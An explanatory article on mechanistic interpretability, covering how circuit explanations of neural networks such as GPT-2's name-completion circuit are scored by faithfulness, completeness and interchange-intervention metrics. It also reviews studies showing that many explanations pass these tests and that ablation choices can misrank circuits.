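# Whether interpretability metrics show that an explanation captures a network's causal structure

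## How an explanation of a neural network is scored

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine the numbers and operations inside the network as well as its inputs and outputs. A training procedure adjusts the network's millions or billions of numerical weights until it does its task well. Its makers can then inspect every multiplication but often cannot say how the network does the task. A post by the Stanford AI Lab presents this as something of a paradox. Anyone can follow the arithmetic step by step, but doing so does not show whether the network can handle a certain kind of input or whether it is safe to deploy.

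A researcher who offers an *explanation* of a network claims that certain internal parts or variables produce a behaviour and that they act on one another in a certain way. The claim can be false even when it predicts every output correctly, because two networks can reach the same answers by different steps. To be true, it must match the network's *causal structure*, meaning which internal variables influence which others, and by what rule. Researchers cannot determine this from outputs alone, so they intervene by overwriting some of the network's internal values and recording what happens to the output. They then combine many such trials into a score. Some scores measure how well a chosen subset of the network does the task with the rest disabled. Others measure how often a proposed algorithm correctly predicts the effect of swapping internal values between inputs.

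### Components and circuits

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers that a part of the network computes on a given input are its *activation*. Activations change with the input, even though the weights stay fixed after training.

Most current language models are transformers, a design that is unusually convenient to take apart. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and for each token position it keeps a running list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Every component reads from this stream and adds its own output back to it. *Attention heads* move information between positions: a head gives each position a set of weights over the tokens it can draw on, and adds in a weighted mixture of what it finds there. *MLP layers* (the letters stand for multi-layer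 perceptron) transform the information at one position at a time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the result as a sum, leaving aside a rescaling step:

residual stream after layer n = token embeddings + outputs of all attention heads and MLP layers up to layer n

The embeddings are the lists of numbers that initially represent the tokens. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can remove or replace one and then run the rest of the computation. After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into a *logit*, or raw score, for every possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities.

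GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by present standards, but researchers still often study it. *MechRL* (2026) describes it as a graph whose nodes are 144 attention heads, twelve in each of twelve layers, and twelve MLP layers. The edges carry one component's output to another's input. A *circuit* is a subset of these nodes and edges that, according to its proposer, carries out a task. Researchers sometimes look for the circuit behind a single prompt, but Barez and colleagues note that the standard search methods were developed to study whole capabilities, using a dataset of prompts to represent each one.

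### The name-completion task

One such capability, which recurs throughout this literature, is completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the right name, in this case "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) calls this task *indirect object identification* and uses sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave a higher logit to the right name than to the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. The average *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

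A person could solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, crossing out any name that occurs twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that the network does much the same. In their account, some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has already appeared. Other heads carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes a third group, the Name Mover Heads, attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads then copy the name they still attend to strongly, "Mary", into the prediction. Including supporting heads, the circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Wang and colleagues selected only among attention heads, so the explanation does not cover the MLP layers.

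### Disabling the rest of the network

To test whether 26 heads suffice, researchers use *ablation* on the others, replacing their activations with something that carries no useful information about the input. *Zero ablation* sets each activation to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the activation's average level as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

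Wang and colleagues instead used *mean ablation*, which replaces a component's activation with its average over some set of inputs. The average removes whatever varies across that set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of set matters a good deal. Averaging over ordinary task sentences would have kept the fact that one name occurs twice, which is half the solution. They therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, like "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a bottle of milk to". They also averaged separately for each template to preserve the grammatical role of each position.

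Under *resampling*, the replacement is the component's activation on another input. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, report the usual argument for resampling, which is that the component takes only values it produces on some input, while a zero or a mean may not be such a value. However, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, point out that all three kinds of ablation change the inputs to the retained components, even though the connections between those components stay the same.

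### Faithfulness scores

A *faithfulness score* measures how close the network's output stays to the original when a researcher ablates everything outside the explanation. Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56 for the whole network, and the circuit's average differed from this by 0.46, or 13%. They therefore credit the circuit with 87% of the network's performance.

A common current version also subtracts what the network manages with no circuit at all. In the form that Mueller and colleagues use,

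faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(network) − m(nothing)]

where m is a measure of performance such as the logit difference, and "nothing" is the network with every component ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the performance, and 1 that it matches the network. The scale does not stop at either end. GPT-2 small contains heads that push *against* the right name, and a circuit that omits them can outdo the network and score above 1. Whether that is good depends on what the researcher is after, and Mueller and colleagues complain that the literature uses one word for two aims. One is to find the parts that help with the task, in which case more is better. The other is to find every part that affects it, for good or ill, and then any departure from 1 is an error. They propose a separate measure for each.

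The logit difference looks at two tokens and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. A second kind of score compares the entire output, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q this is

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all tokens of P(token) × log [P(token) / Q(token)]

It is zero when the two agree exactly and grows as Q gives low probability to tokens that P favours. Geng and colleagues define faithfulness as the negative of this quantity, averaged over prompts, with the network's output as P and the circuit's as Q:

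F(circuit) = − average over prompts of KL(network's output ‖ circuit's output)

The best possible score is then 0, and all others are negative. *MechRL* rescales the score to 1 − KL/KL(cut), where KL(cut) is the divergence with every edge cut, so 1 again means a perfect match and 0 an empty circuit.

These formulas can give the same circuit different scores. Suppose the network gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8 and "John" 0.2, the circuit gives them 0.6 and 0.4, and ablating everything gives them 0.5 each. The logit differences are 1.39, 0.41 and 0, so the circuit recovers 29% of the performance. The KL divergences from the network are 0.092 for the circuit and 0.193 for the fully ablated network, which gives a rescaled score of 0.53. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also reports how often a circuit puts the correct token first, and this circuit succeeds on that measure because it ranks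 "Mary" first. To interpret a reported "faithfulness of 0.9", a reader needs to know which formula and which ablation produced it.

All of these formulas compare outputs and leave out the steps that produce them. Researchers hope to track *mechanistic faithfulness*, which an explanation has when it describes the steps that the network itself performs. A faithfulness score is evidence about that property, but researchers still disagree about how good the evidence is.

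### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues recognized that an explanation can get a perfect faithfulness score and still leave out half of what a network does. This would happen if the network had two identical sub-circuits running side by side, either of which could produce the answer, and the explanation mentioned only one. Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. When they knocked out all the Name Mover Heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which had mostly been doing something else or contributing little, took over the copying. They named these Backup Name Mover Heads and added eight of them to the circuit.

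Their remedy was a second criterion, *completeness*. A complete circuit should resemble the network even after damage: for every subset K of the circuit, removing K from the circuit and removing K from the whole network should leave about the same performance. Writing F for the average logit difference, they want

|F(circuit without K) − F(network without K)|

to be small for every K. In the network with two parallel sub-circuits, let K be the whole of the one that the explanation mentions. The explanation then has nothing left and fails, while the network carries on with the other.

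Checking every K is impractical, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the differences were small. Then they searched greedily, adding one node at a time to make the difference as large as possible, and found subsets with a difference of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the network's original logit difference. So the same circuit looked complete or badly incomplete depending on how they chose the interventions. A simpler circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as the full circuit. The two differed only on the completeness tests, and even there not under the greedy search, where both did about equally badly.

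Recent papers tend to use a less demanding test. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures completeness by ablating the circuit and checking that performance drops as far as it would if the entire network were ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses a similar test called necessity. This test covers only one case of the older definition, where K is the whole circuit. It detects a complete duplicate of the circuit elsewhere in the network, but it doesn't check what happens when only part of the circuit is removed, which is the check that showed the circuit of Wang and colleagues to be incomplete.

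A third criterion, *minimality*, is meant to exclude unnecessary nodes, since a circuit that included the entire network would be perfectly faithful and complete. It requires that for every node v in the circuit, there is some set K of other nodes such that removing v after K has been removed noticeably changes performance. K is removed first because a node that duplicates another can seem useless while the other is still present. Every node in the name-completion circuit met this criterion, though for some the effect was only about 1% of the original logit difference. Recent work often reports the share of the network's edges that the circuit keeps, which is easier to compute but doesn't show whether any particular node is needed.

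In practice, the criteria conflict. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

### Patching and interchange intervention accuracy

A circuit specifies where a computation happens. To test a claim about *what* a part computes, researchers use *patching*, also called an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, the base, but replace a chosen activation with the value it takes on another input, the source. Resampling ablation uses the same operation to destroy information outside the circuit, whereas patching inserts a specific value to test whether the explanation predicts the result.

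Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers. The proposed algorithm first sums the first two numbers and then adds the third. Somewhere inside the network, then, there should be an activation that plays the part of the partial sum. Suppose the researcher suspects a certain location:

1. Run the algorithm on (1, 2, 3). The partial sum is 3 and the output is 6.
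2. Run it on (4, 5, 6). The partial sum is 9.
3. Put that 9 in place of the 3 in the first run. The algorithm now gives 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Do the same in the network: run it on (1, 2, 3), but overwrite the suspected location with its activation from the run on (4, 5, 6).

If the network outputs 12, the trial supports the hypothesis. Neither input would give 12 by itself (the second sums to 15), so the network had to combine the imported partial sum with its own third number.

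The same paper uses an adding network with three internal numbers to show why finding the information in an activation would not have been enough. The first number equals the sum of the first two inputs, the second equals the sum of all three, and the third equals the last input. A *probe*, a simple model trained to read a quantity off an activation, would find the sum of the first two inputs perfectly in the first number. But the output depends only on the second number. Patching the first number from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) leaves the output at 6.

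A single success could be luck. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, as a success rate:

IIA = (base–source pairs on which the patched network and the patched algorithm give the same output) / (all base–source pairs)

They give a small example in which this score detects a flaw in an explanation that the network's ordinary outputs don't reveal. A network with two hidden units correctly computes logical AND, so it outputs true only when both inputs are true. The hypothesis is that the first unit represents the first input and the second unit represents the second. The four possible inputs make 16 ordered pairs, and patching either of the two units gives 32 trials. The network fails six of them, so its IIA is 81.25%. It fails because each unit also depends slightly on the other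 input. When both inputs are true, the units hold 0.50 and 0.55, which add up to just over the threshold of 1. Patching the first unit's value from (true, false) into the base (false, true) leaves the units holding 0.45 and 0.50. The hypothesised algorithm now has two true values and outputs true, but the network outputs false because its total is only 0.95.

The algorithms tested in language models are still simple, but the scores are less clear-cut. Mueller and colleagues tested whether models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one. They ran a model on 17 + 25, which has a carry, and patched in the supposed carry variable from 30 + 47, which has none. If the model does carry the one, its answer should change from 42 to 32. The variable may lie along a direction in activation space, spread over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural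 Representations* (2023) extends IIA to such directions, which researchers search for by gradient descent. With this method, the carry variable reached an IIA of 65% in the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B and 35% in Gemma-2 2B. On school science questions, a variable for the answer token reached 99% in Llama.

Other tests use the same operation differently. Causal scrubbing, for instance, swaps activations that a hypothesis treats as equivalent and checks whether the network's behaviour stays the same.

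### Causal abstraction, and what the average covers

The theory behind IIA is *causal abstraction*. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each variable in the algorithm corresponds to some part of the network, and intervening on the variable and on that part always has matching effects. The *alignment map* is the function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. The algorithm can omit most of the network's detail, but it must be right about the effect of every intervention it covers.

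Showing that the correspondence always holds requires testing every ordered pair of inputs. In the adding example, digits from 0 to 9 give 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, few enough for a researcher to test them all. A perfect score would then establish the correspondence for the partial sum, given the alignment. Language models have far too many pairs for this, and the researchers who defined IIA say they test a random sample in practice. They also hold that a higher score gives more justification for reasoning about the algorithm in place of the network.

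How strongly a score supports an explanation depends on choices that the score does not show. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) identifies three that are needed to grade an imperfect match: a measure of similarity between outcomes, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic to summarise the results. The usual statistic is the mean, though some theorists prefer to report the worst case. For example, an adding network might go wrong under patching whenever the third number of the base input is 9. Its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would be 90% over all pairs of inputs, but 100% if the numbers in the test inputs happened to go no higher than 8. The worst case over all pairs would be a failure.

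Real test sets involve this kind of selection. Mueller and colleagues discard every example where the model gets the base or source input wrong, which is reasonable if the aim is to explain how the model succeeds. They also note that the choice of source input largely defines the task. If the source sentence replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which is slightly different from the original problem.

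The explanation of the name-completion circuit is incomplete for passages just outside the chosen set. Since the circuit relies on spotting the repeated name, Wang and colleagues guessed that repeating both names would confuse the network. They tried passages that first send John and Mary to the store, then add a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and only then have John hand over the milk. GPT-2 small preferred "John" 23% of the time on these passages, against 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. An extra mention of "John" instead of "Mary" did not have this effect. The explanation succeeded in leading them to a failure they had not yet observed. But in the new passages, the heads that steer the prediction away from "John" also responded to the second "Mary", a pattern that occurs in neither of the sentence sets behind the 87%. Wang and colleagues say that their analysis does not cover it.

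The 87% is an average over sentences that mention Mary once, with one way of filling in the missing activations. IIA and the KL scores are also averages over inputs and interventions that researchers chose. These averages leave open how well an explanation holds for inputs and interventions that nobody tried.

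## A small network with many explanations that all pass

A network with two binary inputs and a handful of neurons has only four possible input combinations, and a computer can list every subset of its parts. A researcher can therefore test every input and every candidate explanation of a given form, which is infeasible for a language model. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for small networks trained on Boolean functions. They tested whether exactly one explanation meets the usual criteria, a property that statisticians call *identifiability*, and found that many do. Their main example is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

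### Two strategies and their counts

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two ways to explain a network. In *where-then-what*, the researcher first finds a circuit, which passes if it reproduces the network's behaviour with zero error. The researcher then interprets the circuit by assigning each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and deciding which of its activations count as true. The interpretation passes if it is consistent, meaning that on every input each neuron's activation stands for the value its gate should output. In *what-then-where*, the researcher starts with an algorithm, here a formula that builds XOR out of simpler gates, and searches the network for places that could hold the formula's intermediate values. The formula passes if patching those places gives perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

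In the XOR network, 85 circuits had zero error, and each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of about 45,500 combinations of a circuit and an interpretation. The other strategy produced 159 perfect mappings between a formula and parts of the network. In a second network, 59 circuits passed. Patching was the more selective test, since it eliminated 52 of 56 candidate formulas, but the remaining four were different algorithms that all had perfect scores. Méloux and colleagues also found that a single algorithm could fit several places in a network equally well.

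### Which of these explanations conflict

Large counts like these can include explanations that do not disagree. If one circuit is the same as another except for a spare connection, both may be sufficient for the task. A researcher who interprets high activations as false instead of true will call an AND gate a NAND gate, but the claim about the network is the same. Two explanations contradict each other when they predict different results for the same intervention.

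Suppose, for example, that an XOR network has two hidden neurons, P and Q, and calculates its output as (P − Q) / 0.3, where an output above 0.5 counts as true.

| Input | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) or (1,0) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One researcher counts P as true at 0.5 or above and Q as true only at 1. P is then OR, Q is AND, and the output is "P and not Q". Another counts P as true only at 1 and Q as true at 0.2 or above, so P is AND, Q is OR, and the output is "Q and not P". Both interpretations are consistent on all four inputs, but they assign different functions to each neuron.

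Patching can distinguish the two researchers' explanations. If we run the network on (0,0) but give P the value 1 that it takes on (1,1), the output becomes 1/0.3, or about 3.3, which counts as true. The researcher who took P for OR would predict this, but the other would predict false. The consistency test could not detect the error because no ordinary input makes P equal 1 while Q is 0. So some of the 45,500 combinations may survive only because the consistency test is weak. But that weakness can't fully explain why several explanations pass, because four formulas also passed the patching test.

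### An XOR network with four hidden neurons

A later series of blog posts examined an XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. Several of its subcircuits reproduced all four outputs, so the posts describe increasingly hard tests to choose between them. *Poking and Editing the Circuits* compares the two leading candidates, numbered 34 and 44 according to which neurons they keep. Both matched the full network even on noisy inputs and inputs far outside the normal range, so the next test used interventions.

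Overwriting neurons inside the circuit with ordinary values favoured number 34 only slightly. With extreme values, most subcircuits passed, probably because the neurons' activation function flattens out at the extremes and hides any differences. When neurons outside the circuit were given extreme values, every subcircuit failed. This counts against all the candidates, because each one treats the neurons outside it as irrelevant to the behaviour.

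*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* tests a subcircuit by patching all of it at once, or everything outside it. Several candidates had perfect scores when only their own activations were swapped between inputs. When all the other activations were swapped instead, number 34 alone scored highest. However, a set of neurons can have several versions that keep different connections, and all the versions of number 34 had the same scores. In some pairs of versions, each included a connection that the other left out. The tests therefore identified a set of neurons, but not which connections between them mattered.

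### A wrong cause that passes every test

An even simpler network has two inputs, X1 and X2. Two internal variables copy them: X3 copies X1, and X4 copies X2. The output, X5, copies X3, so it depends only on X1. But suppose the two inputs are always equal in testing, so the researcher sees only (0,0) and (1,1).

The proposed explanation is a chain of three variables, each of which copies the one before. The middle variable corresponds to X3 and the last to X5. The first should correspond to X1, but a mistaken researcher matches it to X2. The table compares the correct and mistaken versions under interventions on X3. The first four rows are tests the researcher can run, and the last two use inputs that never occur.

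| Input | Intervention | Network's output | Prediction if X1 is the cause | Prediction if X2 is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,0) | set X3 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | set X3 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | none | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0,1) | none | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On the input (1,0), X3 copies the 1 from X1 and the network outputs 1. Under the mistaken explanation, the value comes from X2 instead, so the output should be 0. The mistaken explanation's IIA for patching X3 was 100% on the tested inputs, but it would fall to 50% over all 16 ordered pairs of inputs, because the prediction is right only when X1 equals X2 in the source input. The correct explanation scores 100% in both cases.

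The mistaken explanation is wrong even about (0,0) and (1,1), because X2 does not produce the output on those inputs either. The new input only exposes the error, so adding the condition "valid when X1 equals X2" would correct the explanation's predictions but not its claim about the cause. One could object that every causal model needs some assumption about its inputs, since for any finite set of tests, someone could build a network that matches a given explanation on every test and does something else on the next input. That is true, but an explanation of such a network might still be right about the tested inputs.

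### Is it harmless if several explanations pass?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation need not be unique. On this view, it only has to help people predict or control the network, and if all the explanations that pass did this equally well, it would not matter which one a researcher chose.

In the two-input network, the pragmatic reply works for someone who will only use equal inputs and intervene on X3. But if someone wants to turn the output on (0,0) from 0 to 1 by changing one input, the mistaken explanation would lead them to change X2, which has no effect on the output. The reply assumes that explanations that pass the same tests also make the same predictions in the cases that matter in use, and passing the tests does not establish this.

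The evidence on whether rival circuits are interchangeable in practice is mixed. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites work in which researchers varied the input statistics, kept the task fixed, and found structurally different circuits that carried out the same computation. Its own experiments varied seven choices an analyst has to make, and the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

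### Would stricter tests or larger tasks leave only one?

In the two-input network, stricter tests can refute the mistaken explanation. Adding the input (1,0) is enough, and so is patching X2 alone from (1,1) into (0,0), since the output stays at 0. Reading the weights would also work, because nothing connects X2 to X3. Reading them is less helpful in an ordinary trained network, where a neuron usually has some connection to every neuron in the next layer.

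Requiring the explanation to be as small as possible is less reliable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) shows this with a network in which A and B both copy the input X and the output is "A or B". When everything outside the circuit is set to 0, three circuits reproduce the output perfectly: A alone, B alone, and the two together. Choosing the smallest still leaves A alone and B alone. Each omits half of the mechanism, and because the network is symmetrical, no criterion that treats A and B alike can choose between them.

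Interventions on single components rule out all but one circuit. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1. The circuit with only B lacks A, so it wrongly predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. More generally, as long as some candidate passes every test, adding tests can only reduce the number of candidates that pass them all.

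It is hard to know which tests to add. In this example, even the direction of the patch matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows that, for parallel routes like these, inserting values from a normal run into a corrupted one finds all the components, while inserting corrupted values into a normal run finds only the output. For example, if X is 1 and A alone is set to 0, B keeps the output at 1 and A looks irrelevant. The people who devised the example knew about both routes and could choose their interventions accordingly. A researcher looking at a large network does not know the routes in advance, and some may be active only on certain inputs.

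The problem persisted when Méloux and colleagues made the networks larger, trained them for longer, added noise or trained them on several tasks at once. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, another study of small Boolean networks, found that wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparse networks were only weakly associated with uniqueness. There was some evidence that harder tasks help, because simplifying the task made circuits increasingly redundant.

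GPT-2 is far larger than any of these networks, and it too has many circuits that pass. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched it for circuits that do the name-completion task, with a penalty for reusing connections, or edges, from circuits they had already found. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, got every example right, though each contained less than 4% of the network's edges. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. As the search went on to 20 circuits, the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking.

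That is strong evidence against a unique circuit under this criterion, but the criterion is fairly lenient. Chen and colleagues set all edges outside the circuit to zero and counted an answer as right if the correct name was more probable than the wrong one. A circuit could pass without matching the network's probabilities for those two names, let alone for the rest of the vocabulary.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) searched exhaustively inside language models by limiting each search to 12 neurons. The test questions had two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar, or from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their activations from a simpler question that asked only for the first step, such as who the main character of *The Lion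 King* is. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba" or "France", to the correct one. He then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

A few neurons were often enough to change the answer, and sometimes two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so. Among the questions where the full group changed the answer, there were such pairs for 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. They were more common when the model had been less sure of its original answer (13 of 15 questions, against 4 of 13 when it was surer), although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after looking at some of the results. The search covered only the 12 neurons, so these figures may understate how many alternatives exist.

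### Can several explanations be true at different levels?

Some explanations differ only in how much detail they give. In the two-input network, "the output equals X1" and "X3 copies X1, and the output copies X3" are both true, and leaving X3 out of the second gives the first. Similarly, in the network with A and B, a researcher can merge A and B into a single variable that copies the input, which gives a correct but coarser account. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that causal abstraction could handle duplicate routes this way, though the coarser account doesn't cover what happens when A is 1 and B is 0.

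Omitting detail from "X1 is the cause" cannot turn it into "X2 is the cause", and the two explanations make opposite predictions for (1,0). The two interpretations of P and Q are also at the same level, since both are about which gate a particular neuron computes.

Real explanations are harder to sort into compatible and incompatible ones, partly because, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out, the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. That paper studies how to determine whether two models share an interpretation without first writing the interpretation down. For the XOR network of Méloux and colleagues, all 45,500 combinations agree at least that the network computes XOR, but its outputs on four inputs had already established that.

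## Circuits of equal size that the score ranks in the wrong order

When several circuits reproduce a behaviour, researchers usually report the one with the highest faithfulness score, which makes sense only if better circuits tend to score higher. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gave an early reason to doubt this, showing that the score of a single published circuit can change drastically with the details of the ablation. Geng and colleagues then tested whether the score can rank two circuits of the same size in the wrong order.

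### How far published scores move

Miller and colleagues list six choices that any ablation test involves. A researcher has to decide how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate whole components or single edges, and what values to substitute for the ablated activations. The ablation can cover every token position or only some. It can remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one, and it can target the circuit or everything outside it. Seven earlier studies each used a different combination of these choices.

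Miller and colleagues' main case was the name-completion circuit of Wang and colleagues, which had scored 87%. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating whole heads, so the heads they kept could still exchange signals over edges that the circuit leaves out. When Miller and colleagues ablated those edges too, the logit difference rose to nearly 150% of the network's, according to their blog post, *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*. The circuit as described therefore matched the network less well than the larger circuit that Wang and colleagues had in effect tested. In other networks, keeping the extra edges has inflated the circuit's score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that on a copying task, keeping every outgoing edge of a circuit's components, instead of only the selected edges, raised accuracy by up to 85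 percentage points.

The name-completion score fell when Miller and colleagues replaced mean ablation with resampling, and again when they ablated at every token position. It rose as they used more prompts to compute the mean.

The score also depended on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the network's. Suppose the network's differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The averages are 2.05 and 2, so the circuit recovers 98%. If each prompt is scored separately, the circuit recovers 75% on the first and 1,000% on the second. On the real prompts, some individual scores were above 10,000%, and few were close to 100%.

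An ablation can do more than delete information, as happens with a circuit for recalling which of three sports a famous athlete plays. With mean ablation of the whole network, accuracy was about 33%, the rate expected from guessing. Resampling inserts activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, which pushes the network towards a wrong answer. The circuit's accuracy then dropped to zero. Miller and colleagues don't think this refutes the original study, which was only meant to find where the recall happens.

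Miller and colleagues also looked at a tiny network, compiled from a known program, that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only token positions. These are the same in every prompt, so resampling preserves them and the circuit works without that edge. Zero ablation removes them, so the circuit works only if it includes the edge. They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until someone chooses an ablation. In name completion, a circuit tested with zero ablation has to include whatever makes GPT-2 output a name at all, whereas averaging over similar sentences preserves that information outside the circuit.

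A commenter on *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* argued that a clear enough question always has a correct ablation, and a reply on the paper's behalf agreed. On this view, scores from different ablations don't conflict, because they are answers to different questions. That seems right, but someone who wants to know how the network works in normal use, when nothing is ablated, still has to pick one of these scores to choose between circuits.

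### Testing the order of two circuits

A change of ablation might raise or lower every circuit's score together and leave their order alone. To find out, Geng and colleagues measured two things for each circuit S. One is its faithfulness score F(S), the negative KL divergence, on a set of validation prompts. The other, Q(S), is the share of answers on separate test prompts that match the answers of the intact network, mistakes included. They always measure Q with everything outside the circuit resampled, whichever ablation they use for F. A pair of circuits, B and W, is *misranked* when

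Q(B) > Q(W) and F(W) > F(B)

so that W has the higher score although B reproduces more of the network's answers.

The experiments cover fourteen tasks. Four use ordinary trained language models: name completion, Greater-Than (finishing "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year), Docstring (predicting the next argument name in a Python function's documentation) and Acronym (predicting the letters of an acronym). For Greater-Than, any later year is treated as correct when computing Q. The other ten tasks use small networks that researchers built to contain a known circuit. Each task has a reference circuit, taken either from a published analysis or from the network's construction.

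Smaller circuits preserve less behaviour than larger ones, so all the comparisons are between circuits of equal size. Geng and colleagues made variants of each reference circuit by replacing some of its parts with the same number from outside it. They made 30 versions with a single part replaced, and 30 each with 5, 10, 20, 50 and 75% of the circuit replaced. For name completion, this gave 180 candidates, which form 16,110 pairs. No search method produced these candidates, so a bad search could not explain any misranking.

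Each task had 100 validation prompts and 100 test prompts. For resampling, each prompt received activations from three other prompts, called donors, and the donors were the same for every circuit.

The table gives the share of candidate pairs that the score misranked on the four language-model tasks. The numbers in brackets are the average loss in Q, in percentage points, from choosing the higher-scoring circuit in a misranked pair.

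| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronym | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

A score unrelated to Q would misrank about half the pairs. The score does fairly well under resampling, where it misranks between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs. On Greater-Than under zero ablation, it does no better than chance, and the average loss is 25.5 points. In the ten built networks, it misranks between 0.7% and 16.3% of pairs under resampling and up to 70.2% under zero ablation.

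Zero ablation isn't always the worst choice. When Geng and colleagues compared the published name-completion circuit with its edited versions, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of the pairs and zero ablation only 3.9%. A score can also rank the right circuit correctly but rank the others poorly. In one built network, no ablation misranked any comparison with the known circuit, but zero ablation misranked 18.2% of the pairs of edited circuits.

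Changing the formula didn't help much either. With resampling, across all fourteen tasks, the KL score misranked 3.7% of candidate pairs, the logit difference 6.1%, and a similar measure based on probabilities 5.2%.

### Circuits from discovery methods

Nobody would propose most of these edited circuits as an explanation, so Geng and colleagues repeated the test on circuits from four automated search methods. ACDC tests edges one by one and removes those whose ablation barely changes the output. EAP estimates the effect of every edge from gradients, and EAP-IG refines the estimate by averaging gradients over several steps. Edge-SP learns which edges to keep by gradient descent. They ran each method 30 times on each task and collected 1,680 circuits, each the same size as the task's reference circuit.

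Under resampling on the four language-model tasks, the KL score misranked 13.2% of the pairs of circuits from Edge-SP, 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG. These rates are higher than for the edited circuits, but the average losses are smaller, between 0.9 and 2.0 points. Discovered circuits are often nearly as good as each other. On Greater-Than, for example, the EAP-IG circuits had an average Q of 99.7%. The choice of ablation mattered here too, and the rate for EAP-IG rose to 46.2% under mean ablation.

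### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues put the misrankings down to what they call *context distortion*. It works as follows:

1. The researcher keeps the circuit and replaces the signals on all excluded connections.
2. A retained component now reads a mixture of genuine and replaced signals.
3. It computes a new activation from this mixture, which may be one that it would never produce on that prompt in normal use.
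4. Later components in the circuit read the altered activation and recompute in turn.

Two circuits of the same size can differ in how much they depend on the replaced signals. One may score higher because the replacements disrupt it less, even if it contributes less to the intact network's output.

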